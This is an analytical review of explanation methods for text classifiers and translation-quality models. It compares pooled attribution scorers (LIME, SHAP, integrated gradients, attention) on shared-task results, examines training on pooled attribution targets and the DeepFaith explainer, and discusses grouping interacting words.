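| Layer gradient-times-activation | 0.567 | 0.534 |
| Occlusion | 0.590 | 0.533 |
| SHAP | 0.589 | 0.571 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 0.618 | 0.587 |
| LIME on XMoverScore | 0.639 | 0.608 |
| Gradient methods, mean | 0.561 | 0.554 |
| Gradient methods, maximum | 0.599 | 0.574 |
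| LIME, SHAP and occlusion, mean | 0.627 | 0.585 |
| LIME, SHAP and occlusion, maximum | 0.674 | 0.612 |
| All methods, mean | 0.589 | 0.570 |
| All methods, maximum | 0.618 | 0.589 |

The full results of Eksi and colleagues don't support their conclusion that pools outperformed single scorers in all cases. They tried eight combinations of scorers on two language pairs. In those 16 comparisons, the mean had a higher AUC than the best single scorer in the combination three times and tied with it once. The maximum beat the best single scorer ten times. With the maximum, one high score is enough to put a word near the top, which helps if different scorers find different errors. However, Eksi and colleagues describe no rescaling before pooling, so the scorers with the largest numbers may have dominated the pooled scores.

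Ignoring the sign of the scores helped the gradient methods more than pooling did. On Romanian–English, it raised the AUC of DeepLIFT from 0.544 to 0.675 and that of layer gradient-times-activation from 0.567 to 0.645. Unsigned DeepLIFT narrowly beat every pool of signed scores on both language pairs. Taking the maximum of the two unsigned methods added only 0.007 on Romanian–English and 0.001 on Estonian–English.

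This fits Mariotti and colleagues' results on stitched texts, which suggested that gradient scorers can find influential words but get their signs wrong. Part of the gain may come from a change in how the team combined the scores of a word's pieces, since it took the lowest score for signed methods and the highest for unsigned ones. Ignoring signs lowered LIME's AUC but raised occlusion's, from 0.590 to 0.634 on Romanian–English.

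For the test on Estonian–English and Romanian–English, HeyTUDa submitted the maximum of the two unsigned methods' scores. This had a higher AUC than the LIME baseline on both pairs but a lower average precision. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that the gradient methods did poorly because the team applied them to the embeddings. An embedding represents a word before the network has combined it with its context, but whether a translated word is wrong depends on the source sentence. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras applied integrated gradients to the network's hidden layers instead and reached an AUC of 0.75 on Romanian–English, compared with HeyTUDa's 0.527. The models and test sentences also differed, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

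### LIME averaged with an error detector

The CLIP-UMD team, Kabir and Carpuat (2021), in *The UMD Submission to the Explainable MT Quality Estimation Shared Task*, averaged LIME's scores with the output of a separate model. They had trained this second model to detect differences in meaning between English and French sentences, using artificial errors such as deleted phrases and substituted words. On the test data, the average beat both of its members:

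| | Estonian–English, AUC | AP | Romanian–English, AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.634 | 0.523 |
| Divergence model | 0.725 | 0.536 | 0.717 | 0.462 |
| Average | 0.743 | 0.631 | 0.734 | 0.597 |

The average also scored highest on the other two language pairs, but for those pairs the separate LIME result and the LIME scores in the average came from different rating models. On the Romanian–English development data, the divergence model alone had a higher AUC than the average (0.734 versus 0.728).

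One of the team's examples suggests how the average gains so much precision. The translation is "The acquirer is not a deposit exception", in which only "is" and "not" are correct. The last row below is the mean of the published numbers, with LIME's signs reversed so that high scores indicate errors:

| | The | acquirer | is | not | a | deposit | exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, reversed | 0.034 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.023 | −0.006 | 0.039 | 0.096 |
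| Divergence model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.022 | 0.012 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.048 |

The divergence model scores each word one or zero, and that gap is so much larger than the differences between LIME's scores that it determines which words rank first in the mean. LIME only affects the order within each group. The mean still has an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for LIME and 0.83 for the divergence model, which leaves five words tied. If the team averaged scores like these without rescaling them, much of its gain could come from breaking ties.

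The divergence model does not use the rating model whose prediction needs explaining. Adding the divergence model's output can therefore make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

### Attention scaled by value norms

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. A head multiplies each token's weight by the token's value vector, the information that the token passes on. A large weight has little effect if this vector is close to zero. The IST-Unbabel team, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021), in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, therefore multiplied each attention weight by the norm (length) of the value vector. This gave the best AUC of all the scorers they tried on the validation data:

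| Scorer | Romanian–English | Estonian–English |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × value norm | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Attention weights | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × attention output | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gradient × hidden states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion, with a mask token | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The comparison favours attention because the team reports the heads, out of the rating model's 384, that agreed best with the human marks on these same sentences. The team had no similar range of LIME or occlusion versions to choose from. But luck in choosing heads cannot explain the whole lead, since the team's final system reached an AUC of 0.88 on new Romanian–English sentences, compared with 0.63 for the LIME baseline.

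The final system averaged attention × value norm scores from rating models built on different language models. In the most detailed comparison, Treviso and colleagues averaged four sets of scores. On Romanian–English, the four sets had AUCs of 0.81, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.76, and their average had 0.84. On Estonian–English, the best single set had 0.74 and the average had 0.76. Including the weakest of the four sets raised the average's AUC by 0.002 on Romanian–English and 0.009 on Estonian–English.

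The scores all used the same formula but came from three separately trained rating models. Their average may find errors well, but it does not explain any one model's prediction.

### Several heads of one model

Averaging heads within a single model avoids that problem. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, did this for the follow-up competition at WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. They multiplied attention weights by the norm of the gradient of the value vectors, then averaged the scores of the five best heads. They chose the heads on one half of the development data and tested them on the other half. The table shows the mean of AUC, average precision and recall at top-K for two language models, InfoXLM and RemBERT:

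| Language model and test data | Without averaging | Average of five heads |
|---|---|---|
| InfoXLM, five pairs with general quality ratings | 0.563 | 0.588 |
| InfoXLM, three pairs with expert error annotation | 0.524 | 0.563 |
| RemBERT, the same five pairs | 0.577 | 0.598 |
| RemBERT, the same three pairs | 0.485 | 0.525 |

Averaging helped on all eight language pairs with both language models, and it helped more than the new formula did. With InfoXLM, replacing the value norm with the gradient norm raised the two results by only 0.001 and 0.014.

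The rules of WMT's Task 2 barred teams from training on word-level labels, but the CometKiwi team used such labels to choose its attention heads. For English–Yoruba, which had no development data, the team used the heads that appeared most often in the averages for other language pairs.

Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, again averaged five heads, this time to explain two models that rate a translation by comparing it with a human one. UniTE reads all the sentences together, and its best scorer was attention multiplied by gradient norms, with an AUC of 0.693. COMET encodes each sentence separately, and for this model, measuring how closely each translated word matched the human translation did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.679 against 0.669. The best scorer therefore depended on how the model worked, even though the errors were the same.

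Rei and colleagues also describe a German translation with one major error. COMET gave the translation a low rating, but the highlighted words did not include the error. The researchers consider the highlights consistent with the rating, even though experts would disagree with both. An explanation like this may be faithful, but it would fail the Eval4NLP test.

### Variants of one scorer and different scorers

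CometKiwi's five heads are variants of one scorer. They share a formula, and a high score means the same thing for each, so averaging them mainly reduces the noise of individual heads. HeyTUDa combined different scorers, which measure different things on different scales. Averaging the heads beat the unpooled scores in all 16 comparisons, while HeyTUDa's averages beat their best individual scorer in only three of 16.

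CometKiwi also left out the weak heads, so this does not prove that averaging variants works better than averaging different scorers. In the IST-Unbabel results for one layer of the Romanian–English model, the AUCs of the 16 heads ranged from 0.45 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.69. Averaging the scores of all 16, including the weak heads, gave 0.74, better than a typical head but worse than the best. The error identity for averages predicts the same pattern for squared errors, though AUC is a different measure. None of these teams compared equally good sets of variants and of different scorers, as a fair test would require.

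For the four scorers compared here, the equivalent of averaging attention heads would be to average several LIME runs, or integrated gradients from several baselines. Averaging LIME runs would reduce sampling noise, but not any bias from LIME's settings.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several years after the competition, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, also looked for errors without word-level labels, but they used the translation model's own uncertainty instead of explaining a rating model. One of their best methods runs the translation model ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the log-probability of each word varies.

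On translations into Italian and Dutch that six professionals had each corrected, this method had an average precision of 0.26. Random scores had 0.17, and the professionals' corrections matched one another's with an average of 0.28. A scorer can therefore disagree with one person's marks about as much as another professional would. Sarti and colleagues found that the ranking of the better methods could depend on the annotator, so small differences between scorers mean little. The Eval4NLP organisers reduced this problem by taking a majority vote among annotators.

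*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) tests scorers by how much their scores help another model to translate. For French–English, the baseline had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) of 27.0. The best results were 55.8 with attention weights, 40.1 with integrated gradients and 37.6 with gradient-times-input. Attention again beat the gradient scorers, but this test does not measure agreement with human error marks.

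## Using pooled scores as a training target

Pooled scores can also be used to train either the classifier itself, so that its own token scores match the pooled ones, or a second network that scores tokens for the unchanged classifier. Both approaches have been tried on text, but only the second produces explanations of an existing classifier.

### Scores from two models

In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training*, researchers at Peking University and elsewhere trained RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, to recognise the intent behind a short request. They used three datasets:

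- HWU64 has 64 intents from 18 everyday domains, such as alarms, cooking and transport.
- Banking77 has 13,083 messages from bank customers, with 77 intents.
- Clinc150 has 22,500 requests, spread evenly over 150 intents.

Many intents share words. Requests to set an alarm and to check one both contain "alarm", so only the verb separates them. On Banking77, LIME often gave high scores to words that several intents share, and an ordinarily trained classifier mostly erred by confusing those intents. SHAP's scores correlated at 0.8 with LIME's, so SHAP would have added little.

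The researchers therefore designed a scorer called the class-aware attribution prior (CAP), where "prior" means scores computed before training. CAP works as follows:

1. Give Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model, the request together with instructions and the full list of intents.
2. Mask random words in 100 different ways and record the probability p of the correct intent each time.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts −1/log p from which words were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

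Apart from the list of intents in the prompt, this is close to LIME. The researchers use the logarithm because the probability of a label several tokens long can be tiny. But the formula also magnifies small changes in Llama's confidence when it is nearly certain of the intent, and these changes can dominate the fit. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the predicted quantity from 99.5 to 9.5, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 lowers it only from 1.4 to 0.4.

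The LIME scores also come from Llama, while the integrated gradients come from a RoBERTa classifier trained in the ordinary way. The pool therefore mixes explanations of two models and does not faithfully explain either.

### The training loss

The researchers pool the three normalised sets of scores by mean or maximum, then train a new RoBERTa classifier to minimise

L = L_ce + β‖a_p − a_s‖²

The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives the correct intent a high probability. In the second term, a_p is the pool's list of scores and a_s is the list of integrated gradients scores for the classifier in training, also normalised. The weight β is 1.

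Here is an invented example for the request "check the alarm":

| Word | LIME | CAP | Integrated gradients | Mean (a_p) | New classifier (a_s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| alarm | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The squared distance between the last two columns is 0.11. If the classifier gives the correct intent a probability of 0.80, the cross-entropy is 0.22 and the total loss is 0.33. The squared-distance term pushes the classifier to rely more on "check" and less on "the". But "alarm" still has the highest target, because LIME and integrated gradients outweigh CAP, the scorer designed to pick out the distinguishing word.

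### Results with five examples per intent

The researchers first trained with only five examples of each intent. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training target | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56 | 74.04 | 87.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.04 | 79.09 | 89.58 |
| LIME | 77.13 | 78.50 | 89.24 |
| CAP | 76.57 | 78.83 | 89.20 |
| LIME + integrated gradients | 77.88 | 78.57 | 89.64 |
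| CAP + integrated gradients | 78.16 | 78.89 | 89.58 |
| CAP + LIME | 77.50 | 78.31 | 89.00 |
| All three | 79.09 | 78.63 | 89.69 |

Every target improved on ordinary training, but pooling the targets added much less than using a single one did. The pool of three scored 1.96 points above the best single target on HWU64 and 0.11 above it on Clinc150. On Banking77 it scored 0.46 points below integrated gradients alone.

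The gain on HWU64 also depends on the pooling rule. The maximum gave 79.09% and the mean 77.41%, only 0.28 points above LIME alone. The researchers report that they chose between the two rules on validation data. In all 12 combinations of pool and dataset, the rule they chose also had the higher test accuracy, even though three of the gaps were below 0.2 points. Choosing on good validation data could produce that result, but so could choosing on test accuracy. Targets from a single scorer had only one version, so they involved no such choice. The researchers report no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

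The researchers also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both divided by the original probability and expressed in percent. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then sufficiency (lower is better):

| Training target | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.52 / 34.97 | 67.06 / 38.30 | 65.38 / 30.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.93 / 32.67 | 68.05 / 36.79 | 67.09 / 26.36 |
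| LIME | 68.79 / 31.53 | 73.21 / 33.19 | 71.23 / 26.68 |
| CAP | 68.35 / 29.76 | 72.95 / 30.98 | 65.69 / 26.35 |
| CAP + LIME | 69.12 / 24.55 | 73.87 / 31.70 | 73.66 / 24.34 |
| All three | 69.17 / 30.66 | 73.97 / 31.57 | 70.59 / 25.53 |

On Clinc150, the pool of three had lower comprehensiveness than LIME alone. On HWU64 and Banking77, it had worse sufficiency than CAP alone. Leaving integrated gradients out of the pool lowered comprehensiveness by at most 0.10 points on those two datasets and improved sufficiency by six points on HWU64. The pool of CAP and LIME therefore looks like the better target for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although it was less accurate than the pool of three on every dataset.

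### Results with all the training data

On Banking77, the researchers repeated the experiment with the full training set:

| Training target | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy on altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.63 | 56.73 | 35.87 | 70.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.02 | 61.75 | 32.81 | 77.91 |
| LIME | 92.82 | 62.87 | 32.23 | 75.85 |
| CAP | 93.41 | 68.00 | 24.30 | 78.20 |
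| All three | 93.51 | 68.21 | 23.98 | 84.97 |

Training on the pooled scores gave the best result in every column, but on the ordinary test requests, CAP alone gave almost all of the same gain. Adding LIME and integrated gradients raised accuracy by 0.10 points and comprehensiveness by 0.21.

The pool's large gain was on altered requests, where it beat CAP by 6.8 points. It also came first on altered requests in all three five-example experiments, by 3.3 points on HWU64 and by less than one point on the other two datasets. To make these requests, the researchers had GPT-4o add keywords from a different intent or replace the original keywords with them. They took the keywords from CAP's scores, which might favour classifiers trained on CAP. But in the five-example experiments, CAP alone beat LIME on altered requests only on Banking77, so any such advantage was probably small.

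The swaps are a bigger problem because they can change the intent, as when "set an alarm" becomes "check an alarm". If the original label still counts as correct, as the researchers' description suggests, the test penalises a classifier for reading the new verb properly.

### Why higher faithfulness scores do not validate the pool

Each row of these tables describes a different classifier. Training changes a classifier's probabilities, the words it relies on and how it reacts to missing words, all of which affect comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A rise in comprehensiveness from 56.73 to 68.21 therefore doesn't show that the pool would have explained the original classifier better than LIME or integrated gradients.

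Edin and colleagues measured how much the classifier alone can affect comprehensiveness scores. For short Yelp reviews, they tried every order of deleting the words and recorded the highest comprehensiveness that any explanation could reach. The limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first classifier but poor for the second.

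The way a classifier combines words also changes the limit. Edin and colleagues compare two formulas with four inputs, all present:

- 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

With the first formula, deleting x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in that order brings the total fall in output to 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. With the second formula, deleting x₁ lowers the output by 0.7 and deleting x₃ next brings the total fall to 1.0, where it stays, so the average over four deletions is 0.925. These are the best possible orders for both formulas. A classifier that changes from accepting any one of several words to requiring them together can therefore gain comprehensiveness without any improvement in its explanations.

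Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores even when two classifiers differ only in their random seed. On AG News, the comprehensiveness rankings of models before and after rescaling had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.90 for rankings of scorers applied to one model. Dividing the fall in probability by the original probability, as in the intent experiments, does not correct for these limits.

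Hsia and colleagues deliberately inflated the scores by adding a detector that recognises texts with missing words and returns whichever probability scores best. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above LIME's 0.38 on the unmodified classifier. This shows that changing the classifier can give a worthless explanation a high score, though nothing suggests that the RoBERTa classifiers learned to behave like the detector.

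A direct test of the pool would keep one RoBERTa classifier fixed, delete the top words from integrated gradients, LIME, CAP and the pool in turn, and compare the results. The researchers don't report this test or specify which scorer they used to pick the words for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If they used integrated gradients, training had directly shaped the scores used in the evaluation.

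### Does the classifier really use the target words?

Even if the classifier's integrated gradients match the target, other scorers may show that it still relies on different words. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested for this in sentiment classifiers trained to match human rationales. They trained each classifier with a similar two-part loss and a single scorer, then checked it with several others.

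Training with attention weights from the top layer raised the AUC of those weights against the human rationales from 0.356 to 0.786, while the AUC of gradient-times-input stayed at 0.51. The classifier changed its top-layer attention, but there was little sign that it relied more on the words people had marked.

Gradient-times-input was harder to satisfy in this superficial way, because it depends on computations throughout the network. With the ordinary two-part loss, its AUC rose only from 0.507 to 0.538. When Ferreira and colleagues then forced the explanation term close to its minimum, the AUC for gradient-times-input reached 0.815, and the other scorers also moved closer to the human rationales. But on film reviews from a different source, the average F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with large differences between training runs.

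Integrated gradients also depends on the whole network, so the RoBERTa classifiers' training target may also have been hard to meet through superficial changes. It is unknown whether the classifiers came to rely on the pool's words, because the intent experiments include no check with a second scorer.

The higher accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Training with attention weights raised Ferreira and colleagues' average F1 on the same film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, although the other scorers barely changed. Using human rationales and four language models, Kamp and colleagues found that a good sufficiency score did not predict whether training on a rationale would improve the classifier. In the intent experiments, a useful control would be to train on the pool's scores after shuffling them within each request. If accuracy still rose, the benefit would come from having a second training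 term and not from the particular words.

### DeepFaith: a new scorer for a fixed classifier

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, a transformer, to explain it. The transformer reads a text and gives every token a score between 0 and 1. Once trained, it scores a text in one forward pass, without running the classifier.

For text, the training scores come from eight methods: integrated gradients, LIME, occlusion, plain gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and feature ablation, which replaces features and records the change in output. Gradient-times-input is not in the text pool. Guo and colleagues prepare the scores for each text in three steps:

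1. Compare every pair of explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. If several explanations are more similar than a threshold of 0.60 to 0.65, keep only the first.
2. Grade the remaining explanations with ten faithfulness tests. Discard any explanation that falls in roughly the worst fifth on any test.
3. Copy the text once for every surviving explanation, and use each pair as a training example.

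The filter favours explanations without a serious weakness. It discards one that comes first on nine tests and last on the tenth, but can keep one that is mediocre on all ten. Removing near-duplicates also prevents several similar scorers from outweighing a different one, a problem with the plain averages and votes in earlier sections.

Guo and colleagues never average the surviving scores explicitly, but training has a similar effect. The first part of the loss is the mean of

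1 − τ(φ(x), s)

over all the pairs, where φ(x) is the explainer's list of scores, s is a surviving explanation and τ measures similarity. If τ is cosine similarity and a text has K surviving explanations, the terms for that text add up to

K − (φ/‖φ‖) · Σ_j (s_j/‖s_j‖)

This is smallest when φ points in the same direction as the sum of the rescaled explanations, so the ideal output for that text is the plain average of the explanations after each is scaled to the same length. The explainer has to fit thousands of texts at once, so it will only approximate this average.

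The second part of the loss uses the classifier's own behaviour. It deletes random sets of tokens and rewards a high correlation between the total score of the deleted tokens and the resulting fall in the output. Suppose the explainer gives "superb" 0.9 and "acting" 0.4. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.45, deleting "acting" lowers it by 0.15 and deleting both lowers it by 0.55, the correlation is 0.98. The full loss is

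L = α · L_PC + (1 − α) · L_LC

L_PC is the imitation term and L_LC is the negative of the correlation. The weight α starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so the explainer first imitates the existing scorers and later fits how deletions change the classifier's output.

#### Can one scorer be the best on every test?

Guo and colleagues prove that a scorer with the highest possible correlation for every choice of deletions would also be optimal on all ten of their tests. The proof assumes that such a scorer exists, but none does for the toy review. With "superb" present, deleting "tidy" lowers the model's output by 0.3 and deleting "brilliant" doesn't change it, so "tidy" must have a higher score than "brilliant". But deleting "superb" and "brilliant" together lowers the output by 1.0, while deleting "superb" and "tidy" lowers it by 0.3, so "brilliant" must have a higher score than "tidy".

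### Results on IMDb and AG News

Guo and colleagues tested the explainer on film reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AG News), using an LSTM and a transformer classifier for each. They ranked DeepFaith and the eight existing methods from 1 to 9 on every test. The average ranks over the ten tests were:

| Scorer | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
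| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Plain gradients | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Feature ablation | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.5 |

DeepFaith clearly leads on IMDb, but on AG News it only ties with occlusion, one of the methods it learned from. Its result for the AG News LSTM may be slightly overstated, because the main comparison lists its deletion test score as 0.197, while a later table lists 0.297 for the same explainer. The higher value fits its other results better and would change its average rank to 3.0, behind Gradient SHAP.

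LIME came last on both IMDb classifiers, fourth on the AG News LSTM and fifth on the AG News transformer. These ranks are weak evidence of how LIME performs as people normally use it, because Guo and colleagues gave it only 10 samples per text, compared with the usual 5,000. The maximum text length was 128 to 500 tokens, depending on the task, and ten samples cannot determine that many separate scores. Kernel SHAP also had only 10 samples.

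Feature ablation came eighth, fourth, eighth and last on the four tasks, in the order of the table. This is hard to reconcile with occlusion's results. According to the listed settings, occlusion used a window of one token and feature ablation changed one feature at a time, so the two should behave much alike. Their deletion scores, where lower is better, were close on the IMDb transformer, at 0.210 and 0.220, but far apart on the AG News transformer, at 0.163 and 0.554. Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from how their software defined a feature.

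### Overlap between training and evaluation

The ten tests that filtered the training explanations are also the ones that Guo and colleagues used to grade the explainer, and the correlation term has the same form as two of them. This raises the same circularity problem as per-text selection, although here the explainer has to do well on new texts. DeepFaith's rank on each test gives an idea of how much the overlap helped:

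| Test | What it measures | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Total scores against falls in output, 10 tokens deleted at a time | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Infidelity | The same, with random sets of any size | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Total scores against falls in output, across texts | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
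| Monotonicity correlation | Total scores against output variance, over a fixed series of deletions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Region perturbation | Average fall, most important tokens deleted first | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Deletion | Output left during the same deletions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Iterative removal | Share of output lost during the same deletions | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Positive perturbation | Output left, stopping when the prediction changes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
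| Insertion | Output as the most important tokens are added | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative perturbation | Output left, least important tokens deleted first | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

DeepFaith came eighth, eighth, fifth and last on infidelity, even though infidelity compares the same two quantities as the correlation term, so the term does not guarantee good results. The size of the deletions might explain why DeepFaith did so much better on faithfulness correlation. Random sets of any size remove many words together, about half the text on average, which is far more than 10 tokens.

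Training on the correlation term alone also failed. On the IMDb transformer, it gave the worst result of the three versions on all ten tests, with a faithfulness correlation of 0.023, compared with 0.058 for the imitation term alone and 0.162 for the full loss. The explainer evidently needed to learn from the existing scorers first, and the correlation term then improved on what it had learned.

The overlap through the filter is harder to dismiss, because the filter removes explanations that do badly on the same tests used for grading. Four of those tests delete the most important tokens first. Region perturbation and deletion are almost the same test, since one measures the output lost and the other measures the output left. On the IMDb LSTM, their scores add up to between 0.959 and 0.965 for every scorer. Iterative removal repeats the comparison as a proportion. An average rank over ten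 tests therefore counts success at deletion several times.

On the AG News transformer, this repetition favours occlusion, which beats DeepFaith on all four of those tests. DeepFaith does better on insertion and negative perturbation, and the two have the same average rank. Occlusion would be the better choice there for finding the words whose removal changes the prediction most, and DeepFaith for finding words that preserve the prediction on their own.

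In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer to imitate their weighted average of six scorers. Training and evaluation overlap here too, because the explainer's loss contains the same stability and sparseness measures that they used to judge the result.

DeepFaith has one practical advantage over running a pool for every text, which is speed. It took 0.4 to 1.2 milliseconds per text, compared with 16 to 112 for LIME, even though LIME used only ten samples. But all eight scorers and ten tests must first run on the training texts. After training, the explainer runs without the classifier, so its scores won't reflect it if an unusual text makes the classifier behave differently, and the explainer would have to be retrained after any update to the classifier.

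Guo and colleagues did not compare DeepFaith with a plain average of the explanations that survived their filter. Because both would use the same scorers and filter, that comparison would show how much the trained explainer adds to pooling. A test with planted words, like Zhou and Shah's, would also avoid the overlap, because the correct words would not depend on any of the ten tests.

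## Scoring groups of words instead of pooling scorers

Averages, votes, per-text selection and trained explainers all start from scores for single tokens. An alternative is to use the same scorers on groups of words, so that "not good" gets one score instead of two. Whether this makes the scorers agree depends on how the classifier combines the words.

### One interaction, several ways to share it

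Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film is not good" a raw score for "positive" of

F = 0.05·film − 0.10·not + 0.60·good − 1.00·not·good

Each word is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The numbers are invented, and "the" and "is" have no effect. The last term is an interaction, which has an effect only when both words are present.

A functional decomposition writes any model in this form, as a constant plus a term for every feature, every pair, every triple and so on:

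F(x) = f₀ + Σ_i f_i + Σ_{i<j} f_ij + …

The interaction term for a set of words is the classifier's score on those words alone, minus the terms for all its smaller subsets. "Not good" scores −0.50, "not" −0.10, "good" 0.60 and the empty text 0, so the interaction term for "not good" is −0.50 + 0.10 − 0.60 = −1.00.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, used this decomposition to compare explanation methods for tabular data. Each method gives a feature its own term plus some share of every interaction it takes part in, and the methods differ only in the share. For the review, the shares work out as follows:

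| Method | Share of an interaction among n words | film | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the word to an empty text | none | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| SHAP, integrated gradients | 1/n | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| LIME, unweighted | 1/2^(n−1) | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Occlusion | all of it | 0.05 | −1.10 | −0.40 |

The methods agree on "film" but not on whether "good" counts for or against "positive". Integrated gradients divides the interaction equally here because it is a simple product, but it does not divide every interaction equally. The same shares of an interaction produced the conflicting scores for the redundant and joint words in the toy review.

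Averaging several such methods still divides the interaction among the words, because each word gets the average of the shares the methods gave it. For example, the mean of the first and last rows is −0.60 for "not" and 0.10 for "good", the same scores that SHAP and LIME gave. Laberge and colleagues similarly criticize averaging ranks for leaving the root cause of the disagreement uninvestigated.

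### When one explanation is best on every metric

If the classifier treats "not good" as a unit, one can score it as a unit. Removing the pair raises F by 0.50, adding it to an empty text lowers F by 0.50, and the integrated gradients of the two words add up to −0.50. LIME also gives −0.50 if it always keeps or deletes the two words together. Its settings then hardly matter, because a linear model fits the classifier exactly.

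Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that when features are divided into groups, disagreement between explanation methods, and between the metrics used to grade them, comes from interactions between the groups. Without those interactions, a single explanation is best on all the faithfulness metrics they consider.

The condition, according to Papernotes' summary of the same title, is that the model is groupwise additive, meaning that within the relevant region of inputs it has the form

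F(x) = c + Σ_G g_G(words in group G)

Words in the same group can interact in any way. The metrics in the theorem measure errors, such as infidelity, which all fall to zero together.

A similar argument works for comprehensiveness and sufficiency when measured in F, although they are not errors of this kind. When F is a sum of group contributions, the groups whose removal lowers F most are also the groups that preserve most of it when kept alone. The same rationale then scores best on both tests, which was not the case for the toy review.

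Grouping words does not work for gradient-times-input, because its word scores need not add up to the group's effect. It gives "not" −1.10 and "good" −0.40, a total of −1.50, but the pair's whole effect is −0.50. Grouping can therefore bring occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients into agreement while gradient-times-input still disagrees with them.

The right way to group words may also depend on whether the output being explained is the raw score or the probability. Suppose two groups each add 2 to the raw score, and the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither group, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. Adding either group to an empty text raises the probability by 0.38, but removing either when both are present lowers it by only 0.10. The groups therefore interact strongly in the probability, even though their effects on the raw score simply add.

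The methods must also replace missing words in the same way. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) prove in *GRANITE* that when two methods do this, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of that feature's interactions. When the replacements differ, dependence between features also causes disagreement, even in a purely additive model. For example, in a text about New York, a scorer that replaces "York" with the most likely words after "New" will mostly put "York" back and measure little effect, while a scorer that uses a mask token may measure a large one.

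### Merging features that interact

Nobody knows in advance which groups make a real classifier additive. Laberge and Ahmad search for them with an algorithm called AGREED, which Papernotes describes in these steps:

1. Put every feature in a group of its own. For images, start with small square patches.
2. For each group, compare the effect of adding it to the baseline input with the effect of removing it from the full input, and square the difference.
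3. Take the group with the largest difference and estimate its interaction with each possible partner.
4. Merge it with the partner it interacts with most, and repeat until the total difference is below a threshold or the number of groups reaches a target.

For the film review, the squared differences are 0 for "film" and 1.00 each for "not" and "good". The algorithm merges "not" and "good", which reduces all the differences to zero, so it stops.

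Step 2 compares the two extremes in the table above, a method that ignores interactions and one that counts them in full. Both take little compute. Measuring disagreement by correlation instead can encourage pointless merges.

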